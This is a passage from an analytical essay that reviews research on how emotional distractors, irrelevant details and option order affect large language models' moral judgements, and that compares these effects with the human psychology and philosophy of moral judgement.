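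They combined the texts with three datasets. The first, MoralChoice, contains 1,367 short scenarios, each with two possible actions. In about half of them, one action is clearly better, such as helping the victim of a hit-and-run instead of ignoring them. The second was a set of 500 everyday actions from Norm Bank, each of which the models had to call good, acceptable or wrong. The third was a set of 250 posts from "Am I the Asshole?"

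For MoralChoice, they used pairs in which one action followed a moral rule, such as keeping promises, and the other broke it. They did not count the models' choices. They took the probability that a model gave to each answer and calculated a score:

*p*(rule-following) / (*p*(rule-following) + *p*(rule-breaking))

A model that was certain to follow the rule would score 100%, and one with no preference would score 50%. These are the average scores for the scenarios with a clearly better action:

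| Model | No text | Pleasant | Neutral | Unpleasant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 97.6% | 98.1% | 97.9% | 95.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 96.2% | 74.7% | 75.7% | 66.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 98.0% | 99.1% | 98.8% | 86.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 99.8% | 99.7% | 99.6% | 98.8% |

The shift of more than 30% that critics quote comes from the Llama model, which has only about three billion parameters. In the table, its score falls by 29.7 points, or about 31% of its starting value. Most of that fall had little to do with mood, because a neutral text alone lowered the score by 20.5 points. The unpleasant texts lowered it by another 9.2.

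The score also does not show how many choices changed. If a model gave the better action a probability of 66% in every scenario and always chose the more likely option, it would still choose correctly every time. The long text may also have led Llama to choose an option by its position. Shaw and colleagues ran each scenario with the options in both orders and averaged the results, so a model that always picked "A" would score 50% without preferring to break any rule. They do not report how much of the fall came from this.

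Qwen3-4B gives clearer evidence of an effect of mood, since unpleasant texts lowered its score by about 12 points and neutral texts did not lower it. The researchers had also expected unpleasant texts to make models more disapproving, but on the Reddit posts the probability that Qwen3-4B blamed the narrator fell from 48.5% to 12.4% after an unpleasant text. This was the largest shift in any of their main tests, and neutral texts produced most of the same drop.

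GPT-4.1 was much steadier. Its fall of about one point in the clear scenarios was statistically significant, but its change in the ambiguous ones was not. On the Reddit posts, distractors did not make any of its verdicts significantly more or less likely. It did become more likely to call the Norm Bank actions wrong, but neutral texts had the largest effect (from 29.0% to 35.5%), so mood was not the cause. Images had little effect on the two models that the researchers tested with them. The largest change from the score without an image was about 2.2 points, with neutral images.

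In a small test on 50 scenarios, unpleasant texts lowered Qwen3-4B's score by 7.4 points when it answered immediately and by 1.2 when it reasoned first. In one case, after a text about a messy roommate, the model's reasoning considered how a person in a bad mood would probably behave. The prompt described the experience as happening to "you" and then asked what "you" would do, so the model may have been predicting a character's conduct instead of deciding what was right. If so, this part of the study resembles the lawnmower experiment more than the disgust experiments.

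### Emotions that belong to the narrator

Saim and Jiang (2026), in *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?*, added emotions to descriptions of moral cases. In one example, a person buys a pedigree puppy instead of adopting from a shelter, "feeling joy" in one version and "feeling remorse" in another. Seven models rated how acceptable each version was, and also rated the original, which had no added emotion, on a scale from 1 to 7.

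On 4,678 contested situations from "Am I the Asshole?", positive emotions raised Qwen-3-8B's ratings by 1.21 points and negative emotions lowered them by 1.15. GPT-5.1's ratings rose by only 0.12 points with positive emotions and fell by 0.24 with negative ones. Gemini-3-Flash became slightly stricter after either kind of emotion.

The researchers also used claims about what people deserve, in groups of four with two reasonable claims and two unreasonable ones. A woman might expect her boyfriend to take her to dinner because it is their anniversary, or because she cheated on him. Saim and Jiang counted a reversal when adding an emotion switched which pair had the higher average rating. With negative emotions, this happened in the following shares of groups:

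| Model | Groups reversed |
|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20% |
| Qwen-3-8B | 19% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 16% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 7% |
| Qwen-3-30B | 4% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 4% |
| GPT-5.1 | 3% |

The paper describes this as reversing up to 20% of "binary moral judgments", but the models gave ratings, not yes-or-no verdicts. It also doesn't report how often the order changed when a model simply rated the same claims twice, so chance may explain some of the reversals, especially at the bottom of the table. Still, the larger Llama and Qwen models were clearly steadier than the smaller ones.

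It is less clear that the models were wrong to respond to the added emotions. In the study by Shaw and colleagues, the unpleasant experience was unrelated to the case. Here the emotion belongs to the person being judged, and it can be evidence of motive or regret. Some of the edited sentences stated the motive outright by beginning with "Out of" and the emotion. Someone who reads a friend's messages out of fear has a better excuse than someone who does it out of anger. The rating instructions also told models to consider how much the added emotions changed the act's acceptability, which came close to telling them to change their ratings.

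Four people rated 100 of the situations. Their average rating rose from 3.82 for the originals to 4.02 with positive emotions and 4.07 with negative ones. Saim and Jiang conclude that people do not show the models' systematic shifts, and only one of the four showed the full pattern. But four people are too few to establish how people in general respond, and their average shift under negative emotions (+0.25) was as large as GPT-5.1's on the full set (−0.24), but in the opposite direction. Remorse made all four more lenient, as it did the models on average, which supports the view that remorse was relevant to the case.

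### Irrelevant facts inside the case

In ordinary life, morally relevant facts come mixed with irrelevant ones. In 2025, Kilov and colleagues tested how well models could separate them, an ability they call moral sensitivity. Six models and a group of non-experts answered questions about 12 vignettes, listing the morally relevant features, weighing them, explaining why each mattered, reaching a conclusion and saying what other information would help. Another 590 people then compared the answers in pairs, without seeing any official solution.

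The first 12 vignettes came from published datasets and included the Heinz dilemma, in which a man steals a drug. Four of the six models identified relevant features better than the non-experts did, and no model did worse than the non-experts at any of the five tasks.

For a second experiment, the researchers wrote 12 new vignettes that included irrelevant details and left out words such as "steal" or "lie", which show a reader what is at stake. In one, a man called Ethan visits a home to see whether it suits a rescue cat. The vignette mentions the recent rain, a passing train and Ethan's height. It also mentions that the family's three children are thin and wear threadbare clothes, but the reader has to realise that someone may need to check on them.

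This time three models did worse than the non-experts at identifying relevant features. The researchers used a statistical model to estimate that assessors would prefer Claude 3.7 Sonnet's answer to a non-expert's in about 41% of comparisons, Gemini 1.5 Flash's in about 45% and DeepSeek's in about 47%. The other three models did not differ significantly from the non-experts, and neither did a group of professional philosophers.

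Those gaps are real but modest. The researchers also chose the best of several human answers to each vignette but used each model's first answer, so they compared the models with good human answers rather than typical ones. Because the two experiments used different vignettes, they cannot show that irrelevant detail caused the reversal. The new vignettes may have been harder for models for other reasons, such as being absent from their training text. A direct test would present the same vignette with and without the irrelevant detail.

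### The same cases with and without noise

Some of the same researchers ran such a test in July 2026, in *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (Kilov, Yanik Guyot and colleagues, 2026). They had GPT-5.4 write vignettes and kept 1,000 of them. Eight models from early 2026, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, listed the morally relevant features of each vignette, both in plain text and with several kinds of noise added: one of Shaw and colleagues' texts, irrelevant details within the story, or an unrelated earlier conversation.

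To compare the lists, the researchers used another model to turn each feature into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They measured the similarity of two features by the cosine of the angle between their vectors, which is higher when the meanings are closer. For each feature in list *A*, they found the cosine with its closest match in list *B*, then averaged these values to get the similarity from *A* to *B*.

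The eight models' averages ranged from 0.80 to 0.86. Lists for unrelated vignettes scored between 0.57 and 0.69, depending on the model, so the lists stayed far more alike under noise than they would be by chance. A much weaker model, with half a billion parameters, scored about as low as unrelated vignettes in several conditions, which shows that the measure can detect failure.

Kilov and colleagues read this as evidence that current models keep track of what matters despite distractions. That seems broadly right, but they do not report how similar two lists would be if a model answered the same plain vignette twice. Without that figure, we can't tell whether 0.85 means that noise had no effect or that it removed something. The number of features also changed significantly in 34 of the 40 combinations of model and noise. They think the models mostly split up the same content differently,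 though they accept that their measure might be too coarse to detect a moral change. An average can also hide a serious omission, because the score will barely fall if a model lists ten features and drops only the fact that a patient refused treatment.

Stability is not accuracy either, since a model could give the same poor list every time. The three studies of distractors and noise compare as follows:

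| | Kilov and colleagues, 2025 | Shaw and colleagues, 2026 | Kilov and colleagues, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | 12 published and 12 new vignettes | 1,367 scenarios, 500 everyday actions and 250 Reddit posts | 1,000 generated vignettes |
| Noise | Details within the new vignettes | Emotional texts and images | Emotional texts, added details and old chats |
| Models | Six, from 2024 and early 2025 | Three small models and GPT-4.1 | Eight, from early 2026 |
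| Task | Identify and weigh features, then conclude | Choose an action or give a verdict | List relevant features |
| Measure | Which answer assessors preferred | Probability of each answer | Similarity of lists with and without noise |
| People given the same task | Yes | No | No |

The newest study contradicts the others less directly than its optimistic conclusion suggests. Its vignettes include explicit statements of the dilemma. In one, Anika wants to replace a family ritual for sharing out the care of elderly relatives with a paid agency, and the reader learns in the last sentence that she must decide whether respecting family structures is an obligation in itself. The noisy version adds a ticking clock and a tapping spoon but keeps that sentence. Finding the moral issue there is much easier than noticing the thin children in Ethan's story. The models also did not have to give verdicts,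 so a model could list the same features after reading about the drunk man at the station and still choose differently.

### Weak models and weak human evidence

More capable models seem to resist distractors better. GPT-4.1 was steadier than the small models in Shaw and colleagues' tests, and the 2026 models kept their lists of features largely intact while a tiny model could not. But among models with four billion parameters or fewer, Shaw and colleagues found no consistent effect of size, partly because their smallest model scored about 49% without any distractor, which left no room for distractors to lower its score. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a weak model for its time, yet it did worst on the noisy vignettes in Kilov and colleagues' study. That study appeared in conference proceedings in July 2026, when much newer models had already replaced the ones it tested.

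"People do it too" is therefore a poor defence of Llama-3.2-3B, because the parity argument requires people to show the failing to a comparable degree. The best evidence on incidental disgust suggests an average effect close to zero. Most of that evidence comes from people who were given a whole case to judge while exposed to an unpleasant smell or taste, so it is less informative about how well people pick out relevant facts from a cluttered story. In the only direct comparison of that skill in these studies, non-experts did better than three models from 2024 and early 2025 and as well as three others.

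## Judgements that do not fit together

The fifth charge, incoherence across cases, covers several failings. Suppose Farah, a head teacher, has to decide how seriously to treat pupils' misconduct.

- Changing her answer. She calls a case of cheating minor on Monday and serious on Friday.
- Ranking in a circle. She judges cheating worse than bullying, bullying worse than theft, and theft worse than cheating.
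- Ignoring her own principle. She says that intentions matter more than damage, but punishes a pupil who broke a window by accident more than one who threw a stone at it and missed.

Farah could have any one of these failings without the others. For example, she might repeat the same circle of verdicts every week. Lazar uses "consistency" for giving the same answer to the same question, which he treats as a bare minimum. He uses "coherence" for judgements about different cases that make sense together. Consistency still matters, because many psychologists think that stable values anchor people's moral judgements (Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong, 2022).

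### Why a cycle rules out a ranking

Farah's circle breaks transitivity, so no ranking fits it. If each act had a number for how wrong it is, cheating would need a higher number than bullying, and bullying a higher number than theft, so cheating would have a higher number than theft. But Farah's third verdict requires theft to have the higher number.

A few cycles in someone's answers are weak evidence that their judgements are inconsistent, because a person who finds two acts about equally wrong may pick either, which can produce a cycle by chance. *Neural signatures of intransitive preferences* is a commentary by Brown, Davis-Stober and Regenwetter (2015) on a brain study of non-moral choices. They objected that the study's "index of intransitivity" did not rest on any model of how people choose, and they reclassified the participants by testing whether the probabilities of their choices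 could have come from preferences without cycles.

### Sixty sets of moral comparisons

Wasson and colleagues asked this question about Llama 4, GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast. Each set of vignettes had one example of each of seven kinds of wrong: physical harm, emotional harm, unfairness, restricting someone's liberty, disloyalty, disrespect for authority and violating sanctity. In one set, a woman swerves her car to run over a squirrel, a morgue worker eats pizza off a corpse, and a coach's wife sponsors a bake sale for a rival team.

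The researchers asked the models which wrong was worse in each of the 21 possible pairs. They used six sets of vignettes, ranging from more to less severe, and presented each in two orders, which gave 12 sets of answers per model and 60 in all. They then applied three tests to the models' first-token probabilities.

- The weak test asks whether there is a single ranking that the model follows at least half the time in every pair.
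- The strict test asks whether the model follows a single ranking at least 90% of the time in every pair.
- The mixture test allows the model to have several rankings, none with a cycle, and to draw on a different one each time it answers.

| Model | Weak test | Strict test | Mixture test |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 10 of 12 | 6 | 5 |
| DeepSeek | 9 | 0 | 5 |
| Grok | 7 | 1 | 3 |
| Gemini | 6 | 0 | 0 |
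| Llama 4 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| All models | 36 of 60 | 8 | 13 |

Passing the weak test in 36 of 60 sets is far better than chance. Only 5,040 of the 2,097,152 ways to answer 21 either-or questions (0.24%) contain no cycle, so a model that answered at random would almost never pass. In 15 of the 24 sets that failed, only one group of three wrongs formed a cycle, and changing a single answer would have removed it.

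The low mixture scores don't show that the models were especially chaotic, because a model can fail the mixture test while following one ranking almost without exception. Suppose a model judges A worse than B 99% of the time, and B worse than C 99% of the time. If it draws its answers from a mixture of rankings, at most 1% of them can place B as worse than A, and at most 1% can place C as worse than B. At least 98% must therefore rank A as worst, then B, then C, so the model must judge A worse than C at least 98% of the time. A model that does so only 95% of the time fails the test. Some sets did pass the strict test and fail the mixture test.

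The effect of order is more damaging. Swapping the two options in every pair changed the ranking, or changed which wrongs formed cycles, in 26 of 30 cases. In eight of the 30, a single ranking fitted the judgements in one order but not in the other. GPT-5.2 was the steadiest model, with the same result in both orders for three of its six sets. In the squirrel set, Gemini ranked running over the squirrel as the worst wrong in one order and the least bad in the other. A teenager ignoring her parents' curfew rose from sixth to worst.

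Both of Gemini's rankings pass the weak test, so a model can look orderly for reasons unrelated to morality. For example, if every pair lists its options in alphabetical order, a model that always picks the first option will produce the perfectly transitive ranking A, B, C, and if the options are swapped, it will produce C, B, A. Wasson and colleagues accept that transitivity is necessary but not sufficient for weighing moral considerations.

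### How averaging creates order

Researchers often average a model's answers before analysing them. When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's 12 probabilities for every pair, four of the five models passed both the weak test and the mixture test, and only Llama 4 still had cycles. Those four ranked physical harm as worst and disloyalty as least bad, as did most people in the human study that Wasson and colleagues built on.

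An invented example with three wrongs shows how this can happen. Each percentage is how often a model judges the first wrong in a pair to be worse.

| | A over B | B over C | A over C | Resulting order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set 1 | 90% | 90% | 40% | A cycle |
| Set 2 | 40% | 60% | 90% | B, A, C |
| Average | 65% | 75% | 65% | A, B, C |

The average yields a ranking that the model did not follow in either set. Averaging also tends to pull probabilities towards 50%, where the mixture test is easy to pass. If every set fits a mixture of rankings, the average must fit one too, but sets that fail the test can have an average that passes. Gemini failed the test in all 12 of its sets and passed it on the average.

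The averaged rankings of DeepSeek, Grok and Gemini match none of the rankings they gave for individual sets. The paper makes this claim about DeepSeek, Grok and GPT-5.2, but its detailed results show that GPT-5.2's averaged ranking is identical to the one it gave for the squirrel set in both orders.

Averaging over the two orders cancels any preference for the first or second option and may reveal a real preference. Averaging over the six sets of vignettes is harder to justify, since it treats different acts as interchangeable examples of "physical harm". People had also rated the physical harms as more severe than the disloyal acts in every set. In the most severe set, the physical harm is a boy setting traps to kill stray cats, and the disloyal act is an American ambassador joking in Britain about the stupidity of Americans. The agreement between four models and most people about physical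 harm and disloyalty may therefore only show that they all think killing cats is worse than making an unpatriotic joke.

### Whether people faced the same test

Regenwetter, Currie and colleagues (2025), in *(Ir)rationality of Moral Judgment*, applied the same three tests to 28 people. Everyone's choices passed the weak test and the mixture test. The strict test fitted their choices poorly, so people did not follow a single ranking with only occasional slips. The statistical comparison favoured the mixture, in which a person is uncertain but draws on orderly preferences each time they choose.

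People appear to have done clearly better than the models, which had 36 and 13 passes out of 60, but the models faced a harder test in two ways.

Researchers can only estimate a person's probabilities, so they must allow for error. If a person judges A worse than C in nine trials out of 20, the true probability could easily be 50% or more, so the result is compatible with ranking A as worse than C. If a model's probability is known to be 45%, it is incompatible with that ranking.

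The researchers who tested people also pooled their data. Wasson and colleagues cite the study as an example of research that combines responses across items, conditions or blocks, the kind of averaging that made four of the five models look orderly. When both the human and model data were pooled, all 28 people and four of the five models passed the weak and mixture tests. People still did better, but the contrast is much smaller than the figures for separate sets suggest.

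People also did well in *A moral trade-off system produces intuitive judgments that are rational and coherent* (2022), where they said how many civilians a country at war should sacrifice to save soldiers. Each person judged 21 versions of the dilemma twice, with different information about who had taken part willingly. The researchers concluded that people's judgements met a demanding standard of rational choice, even when they compromised between conflicting values. But this test was narrower than comparing squirrels, corpses and bake sales, because it used only one dilemma.

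The models answered without a chain of thought, while nothing stopped people from thinking before they chose.

### Stated values and particular cases

*Are Large Language Models Moral Hypocrites?* by Nunes and colleagues (2024) tests for Farah's third failing, in which a judge endorses a principle and then ignores it. They gave GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 one questionnaire about abstract moral values and another about concrete wrongs. According to MINT Research, the models' answers were about as consistent as people's within each questionnaire. Across the two questionnaires, the models were less consistent than people. Their answers to one accounted for between 1% and 10% of the variation in their answers to the other (measured by R²), compared with between 17% and 38% for people.

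People's stated values predicted their verdicts better, but even at the top of the range they left 62% of the variation unexplained. By the same measure, much of human moral judgement also fails to follow from people's stated values.

The comparison may also be unfair to the models. People have different values, so a questionnaire can measure real differences between them. If researchers ask one model the same questions many times, its answers may differ mainly by chance, and chance variation in one questionnaire cannot predict chance variation in another. R² would then be close to zero even if the model applied its values perfectly. A better test would be to change a model's stated values, for example by telling it to care most about loyalty, and check whether its verdicts change to match.

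GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 are now old models. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* still cites the result as a sign that models' moral representations can be brittle, but we can't infer the size of the gap in current models from a 2024 figure.

### Ladders of better and worse

*Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026) presents one of the most demanding tests of coherence so far. The test is based on the principle that if you prefer A to B, you should normally also prefer an improved version of A to B. Otherwise you prefer the improved A to A, A to B, and B to the improved A, which is a cycle.

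They took statements from earlier research on models' preferences and had Claude Opus 4.6 turn each into a "ladder" of seven versions, from worst to best, by changing one property. Human reviewers revised some ladders, and GPT-5.5 checked all 146, of which 100 passed.

The researchers then compared every rung with 30 unrelated statements, asking the model which state of the world it would prefer. They repeated each comparison 20 times, swapping the order of the options in half of the repeats, and recorded how often the model chose the rung. As the rungs improve, this rate should rise or stay level. If it falls even once between the first rung and the seventh, the whole series fails.

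On average, 59.5% of these series passed. The researchers also measured how many showed a statistically reliable trend as the rungs improved. These are the figures for the six models that they tested with reasoning both off and on:

| Model | Never falls: off | Never falls: on | Reliable trend: off | Reliable trend: on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% | 63.5% | 58.0% |
| GLM-4.5-Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% | 79.1% | 75.8% |
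| GPT-5.4-Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% | 82.3% | 70.0% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 71.9% | 74.0% | 89.6% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% | 77.2% | 66.3% |
| GPT-5.4-Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% | 86.1% | 76.8% |

When two rungs of the same ladder appeared side by side, the models preferred the better one about 97% of the time, so misunderstanding the ladders did not cause the failures. Larger models were also not always more coherent, since GPT-5.4-Mini was more coherent than the full GPT-5.4.

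Ajayi and colleagues conclude that reasoning matters more than model size. Reasoning raised the pass rate for five of the six models, by a lot in the GPT-5.4 family, but lowered it for GLM-4.5-Hybrid. In all six models, however, reasoning reduced the share of series with a reliable trend (last two columns), which complicates the conclusion.

One possible explanation is that a series passes even if the win rate never changes. A model that always prefers the comparison statement scores zero on all seven rungs and passes. This is not incoherent, since a slightly better generator may never outweigh the end of a war, but it gives little evidence that the model has coherent values. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest pass rate, and its average win rates were notably flat. Reasoning may have made models more coherent, but it may also have produced more flat series by making them more decisive.

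A win rate that dips from 50% to 45% and then keeps rising also fails the test, just as one that collapses does. On average, the win rates were quite close to a series that never falls, with a fit of 0.93, where 1 would be perfect.

No people took this test, so it can't show that models are less coherent than people. It required about 420,000 choices from each model, which would take a person nearly 1,200 hours at ten seconds per choice. Researchers could give people a much smaller version, but we don't know how well they would do on it.

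Most of the ladders were not about moral judgement. Of the 100, 29 concerned American politics and 15 concerned personal finances. The paper reports that models were least coherent about personal freedom and religion, and suggests that their training text contains real disagreement on these subjects. But only three ladders were about personal freedom and only one was about religion.

### People who reverse their rankings

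People's moral rankings can change when researchers change the task. In *Moral preference reversals*, Landy, Lemli and colleagues (2024) asked people to judge two options: killing one person directly to save many, and killing one person indirectly to save a few. Participants chose between the options, rated each one, or did a matching task, filling in the number that would make the options equally good. Direct killing ranked as morally better more often in matching than in choosing or rating. The researchers found the same reversals when one person did more than one task.

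*Preference reversals in ethicality judgments of medical treatments* (2025) reports a similar pattern. People seemed to give more weight to numbers when they matched options, and more weight to qualities when they chose between options or rated them. Both papers suggest that people construct at least some moral judgements on the spot, instead of relying on a ranking they already have.

These reversals weaken the idea that a human verdict normally expresses a settled ranking, although they are not cycles and people may still be consistent within one task. People also change their verdicts when dilemmas appear in a different order. A critic can still object to how completely Gemini's ranking reversed when the options swapped places, but cannot assume that a person's ranking would stay the same through every change of method.

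### Cycles that come from plural values

Some incoherence may be a reasonable response to having several values. Suppose Hana has promised too much for one weekend. She must leave her aunt alone after an operation, make a colleague cover her shift, or miss a friend's wedding. She cares about harm, fairness and loyalty, which rank the options differently:

| | Worst | Middle | Least bad |
|---|---|---|---|
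| Harm | Aunt | Shift | Wedding |
| Unfairness | Shift | Wedding | Aunt |
| Disloyalty | Wedding | Aunt | Shift |

If Hana judges one option worse than another when it is worse on two of the three values, then leaving her aunt is worse than skipping the shift, skipping the shift is worse than missing the wedding, and missing the wedding is worse than leaving her aunt. She has a sensible reason for each judgement, but together they form a cycle.

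The philosopher Larry Temkin argues that moral intuitions are often intransitive, so we must give up either transitivity or some strong intuitions. Overcoming Bias' *Intransitivity Is Invisible* replies that moral intuitions vary so much with the person, the moment and the question that we should attribute apparent cycles to error. Hana's case doesn't fully support either side. Her cycle comes from counting values without asking how much each one matters, not from random error. If she scored every option on each value and added up the scores, she could not get a cycle.

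She also has a practical reason to avoid such a cycle. If she would pay a little to swap any option for one she thinks less wrong, she could pay three times and end up with the option she started with. Economists call this a money pump.

Hana might instead think that neither of two options is worse, without thinking them exactly equal. A small improvement to one, such as a neighbour looking in on her aunt for an hour, need not make her prefer it. If a researcher forces her to choose, her answers could form a cycle or fail the ladder test without revealing any contradiction in her beliefs.

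This defence suits a judge who wavers, as the 28 people seem to have done. It suits the models in the ladder study less well because, according to Ajayi and colleagues, the models usually chose decisively, even when their choices did not fit together. Plural values also can't explain a ranking that reverses because two options have swapped places.

People can also have good reason to change their verdicts when they have learned something between judgements. In *Moral decision-making ‘on the fly’* (2025), participants learned new moral rules from feedback on their decisions, and their preferences shifted towards those rules when following them led to utilitarian choices. A model that answers each question in a fresh session learns nothing between questions, so learning can't justify changes in its verdicts.

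Lazar sees coherence as a process of adjusting judgements to one another to resolve apparent contradictions, rather than sticking rigidly to past judgements. On this view, researchers should show judges their own cycles and see what they do next. Neither Wasson and colleagues nor Ajayi and colleagues tried this with their models. Hana could break her cycle by deciding that harm comes first. Researchers could then give her new cases in which harm conflicts with loyalty, and see whether she keeps to that decision.

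## Whether the findings discredit human moral judgement

The fourth premise of the parity argument is that these failings do not make human judgement shallow. If that premise is false, the fact that humans share the failings cannot be used to defend a model.

Sceptics about human moral judgement usually argue that moral beliefs are unjustified, but a belief can be unjustified without being shallow. For example, a doctor may study a blurred scan carefully and still be wrong so often that nobody should act on her reading without a second test. Her reading isn't shallow, because she based it on the right features of the scan. A sceptical argument therefore threatens the fourth premise only if it shows that something other than the morally relevant features produces people's verdicts.

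### Sinnott-Armstrong's argument from framing effects

The philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong argues against moral intuitionism, the view that some moral beliefs are justified even if the believer cannot infer them from anything else. Demaree-Cotton (2014), in *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?*, sets out his argument in five steps:

1. If people form a moral intuition under conditions that make it unreliable, and should know this, it needs inferential confirmation to be justified.
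2. An intuition is unreliable under any conditions in which framing influences it.
3. Framing influences moral intuitions under many conditions.
4. People should know that it does.
5. So under those conditions, moral intuitions need inferential confirmation to be justified.

Inferential confirmation is support for one belief from another. Suppose Leila thinks it wrong to divert the trolley, then learns that many people give the opposite verdict when they read "save" instead of "kill". Sinnott-Armstrong says that she now needs a reason for her verdict beyond the fact that it seems right to her, though he does not say that the verdict is false.

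Demaree-Cotton accepts the first step but argues that the second is too strong, because framing can have a real but weak influence. Framing makes an intuition unreliable only if the framing is likely enough to determine the verdict. Sinnott-Armstrong gives no exact cut-off, but he says a belief is not justified if the believer should think its chance of being wrong is as high as 45%.

One of the experiments Demaree-Cotton reviewed, by Haidt and Baron (1996), concerned a man who lies about a defect in the car he is selling. When participants read first about a stranger buying the car and last about a friend buying it, 88% judged the lie to the friend worse. When they read about the friend first, 66% did. Demaree-Cotton takes the difference to mean a 22% chance that the order determined a given person's verdict. The significant effects in her review averaged about 20%, well short of 45%.

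Her comparison favours Sinnott-Armstrong in one respect. If a question has a right answer, a verdict that flips with the wording is wrong under only one of the two wordings. So if both wordings are equally common and framing determines 20% of verdicts, it would make only 10% of all verdicts wrong.

In other respects, the comparison may make human judgement look more reliable than it is. Framing experiments cannot detect verdicts that are wrong under both wordings, and comparing separate groups gives only the minimum share of people whom the wording could have affected. Outside the laboratory, people may also meet several frames at once. If three independent frames each determined 20% of verdicts, about 49% (1 − 0.8³) would depend on at least one of them. Demaree-Cotton raises this worry herself and replies that nobody had yet studied how such frames combine.

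Andow points out in *Reliable but not home free?* that framing can also change how strong an intuition is. Someone might give the same verdict under two wordings but be nearly certain under one and barely persuaded under the other. She would be wrong to rely on the verdict equally in both cases.

Sinnott-Armstrong's argument is weakest in its last step if he means it to cover every moral belief. Hermann (2017) objects to his move from a high overall error rate to a need to confirm each belief separately. Most of the experiments used dilemmas, and Demaree-Cotton notes that in non-moral judgements, framing has less effect when people hold strong attitudes. None of this gives Leila a reason to doubt that torturing a child is wrong, though she may have good reason to doubt her view of the trolley case.

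### Singer and Greene on pushing and switching

A debunking argument uses the cause of a belief as evidence that the belief is unjustified. In *Ethics and Intuitions* (2005), the philosopher Peter Singer used Greene's early brain-imaging work to make such an argument against the common judgement that it is right to divert the trolley but wrong to push the man off the footbridge.

Greene had found more activity in brain areas associated with emotion when people considered "personal" violations such as pushing. The minority who approved of such acts took longer to answer, as if they had to overcome a first reaction. Singer attributed this reaction to evolution. For most of human history, violence meant hitting, pushing or strangling someone at close range, so the thought of pushing a man to his death provokes an inherited response that the thought of throwing a switch does not. He argued that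 it makes no moral difference that one way of killing was possible a million years ago and the other was not.

Singer acknowledged that Greene's data could not prove any moral view by themselves. His argument also needs the moral claim that closeness is irrelevant. He did not reject every intuition, and kept the judgement that five deaths are worse than one, which he thought might be a "rational intuition" and not a product of our evolutionary past.

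Singer also questioned reflective equilibrium, the philosopher John Rawls's method of adjusting our moral theories and considered judgements until they fit together. He saw little point in building a theory to match judgements that come from evolved reactions. If he is right, coherent verdicts don't prove good judgement, because a person's prejudices can also be coherent.

May, a philosopher who co-wrote the *Nature* paper on moral competence, replies that Singer and Greene beg the question. Experiments suggest that people react more to whether someone is pushed intentionally, or as a means to an end, than to the pushing itself. Utilitarians, who judge acts only by their consequences, think these features make no moral difference, but their opponents think they do. Singer partly answers this by pointing out that most people would divert the trolley onto a loop where a large man's body stops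 it, even though this also uses the man as a means. The rule against using people as means therefore does not fit all the common verdicts, but it doesn't follow that closeness explains them.

The appeal to evolution is also weak because evolution would equally explain why people are horrified by strangling, and nobody thinks we should therefore be less horrified. The origin of a reaction discredits it only if there is a separate reason to think the reaction is mistaken.

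Models can show the same pattern without the same evolutionary history. *A moral Turing test* reports that two early versions of GPT-3.5, given Greene's dilemmas, reproduced the human difference between personal and impersonal cases. They presumably learned it from human writing. If Singer is right, they copied a human error, and if May is right, they copied a sensitivity to something morally relevant. The resemblance to people does not show that the verdicts are good in either case.

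### May's dilemma for debunkers

May (2019), in *Précis of Regard for Reason in the Moral Mind*, summarises the defence of human judgement from his 2018 book. A debunking argument has two premises: that some moral beliefs rest mainly on a certain factor, and that the factor is morally irrelevant. May argues that critics who target a large class of moral beliefs can rarely establish both. Kumar and May (2019), in *How to Debunk Moral Beliefs*, call this the debunker's dilemma. May applies it to the main sceptical arguments:

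| Influence | Do many moral beliefs mainly rest on it? | Is it morally irrelevant? |
|---|---|---|
| Disgust at an unrelated smell | No, it has almost no effect | Yes |
| Disgust at the act itself, such as a politician's corruption | It can influence them | Usually not, since it responds to relevant facts |
| The order of the cases | No, most verdicts stay the same | Yes |
| Evolutionary fitness | No, people judge by values such as altruism and justice | Yes |
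| How far the agent was involved in causing the harm | It has a general influence | Not unless one assumes utilitarianism |

May also argues that people can reach a verdict by reasoning without going through conscious steps. When a film opens on two people in separate rooms of the same home, both looking sad and angry, a viewer may gather at once that they are a couple who have just had a fight. The viewer has drawn an inference without noticing it. May thinks people often reach moral verdicts this way, from information about what an act caused and whether the person intended it.

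Someone who explains a verdict badly, or not at all, may still have based it on the relevant features of the case. This is the most direct defence of the fourth premise against the first two charges. In the experiment by Cushman and colleagues, people's verdicts followed the principle that intended harm is worse than foreseen harm, though fewer than a third of those asked could state a difference between the cases that accounted for their verdicts.

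May accepts debunking arguments against particular beliefs. If people object to harming pets but accept factory farming mainly because pets are cute, for example, that would discredit the difference in their attitudes. He also thinks disagreement between equally well-placed judges is a more serious challenge to moral knowledge than the influence of smells or wording.

The strongest objection to May's dilemma is that an influence can undermine a belief without being its main basis. When the considerations on each side are nearly equal, a small influence can decide the verdict, and these are often the cases in which people most need good judgement. May can treat close cases as another target for selective debunking, but doing so concedes much of the objection.

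Demaree-Cotton argues in *Debunking Arguments in Moral Psychology* that whether an irrelevant influence discredits a belief depends on how the influence works. For example, the choice of the word "kill" in a trolley problem is irrelevant, but it might prompt a relevant thought by making a reader think harder about the man on the side track.

### The same dilemma for models

A defender can ask May's two questions about any effect measured in a model. Some irrelevant factors have only small effects on recent models. In the medical test of three such models, for example, paraphrasing had no statistically clear effect on their choices. In such cases, May's defence works as well for models as it does for people.

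May's defence of human moral judgement fails for Mistral 7B, which usually changed its choice in the self-driving car dilemmas when the two cases swapped places. May says that influences that are both large and morally irrelevant are hard to find in people, but the order of the cases was such an influence on this model. His defence also requires morally relevant features to affect the verdict, but GPT-4o-mini's ratings hardly changed when small edits reversed the meaning of a sentence.

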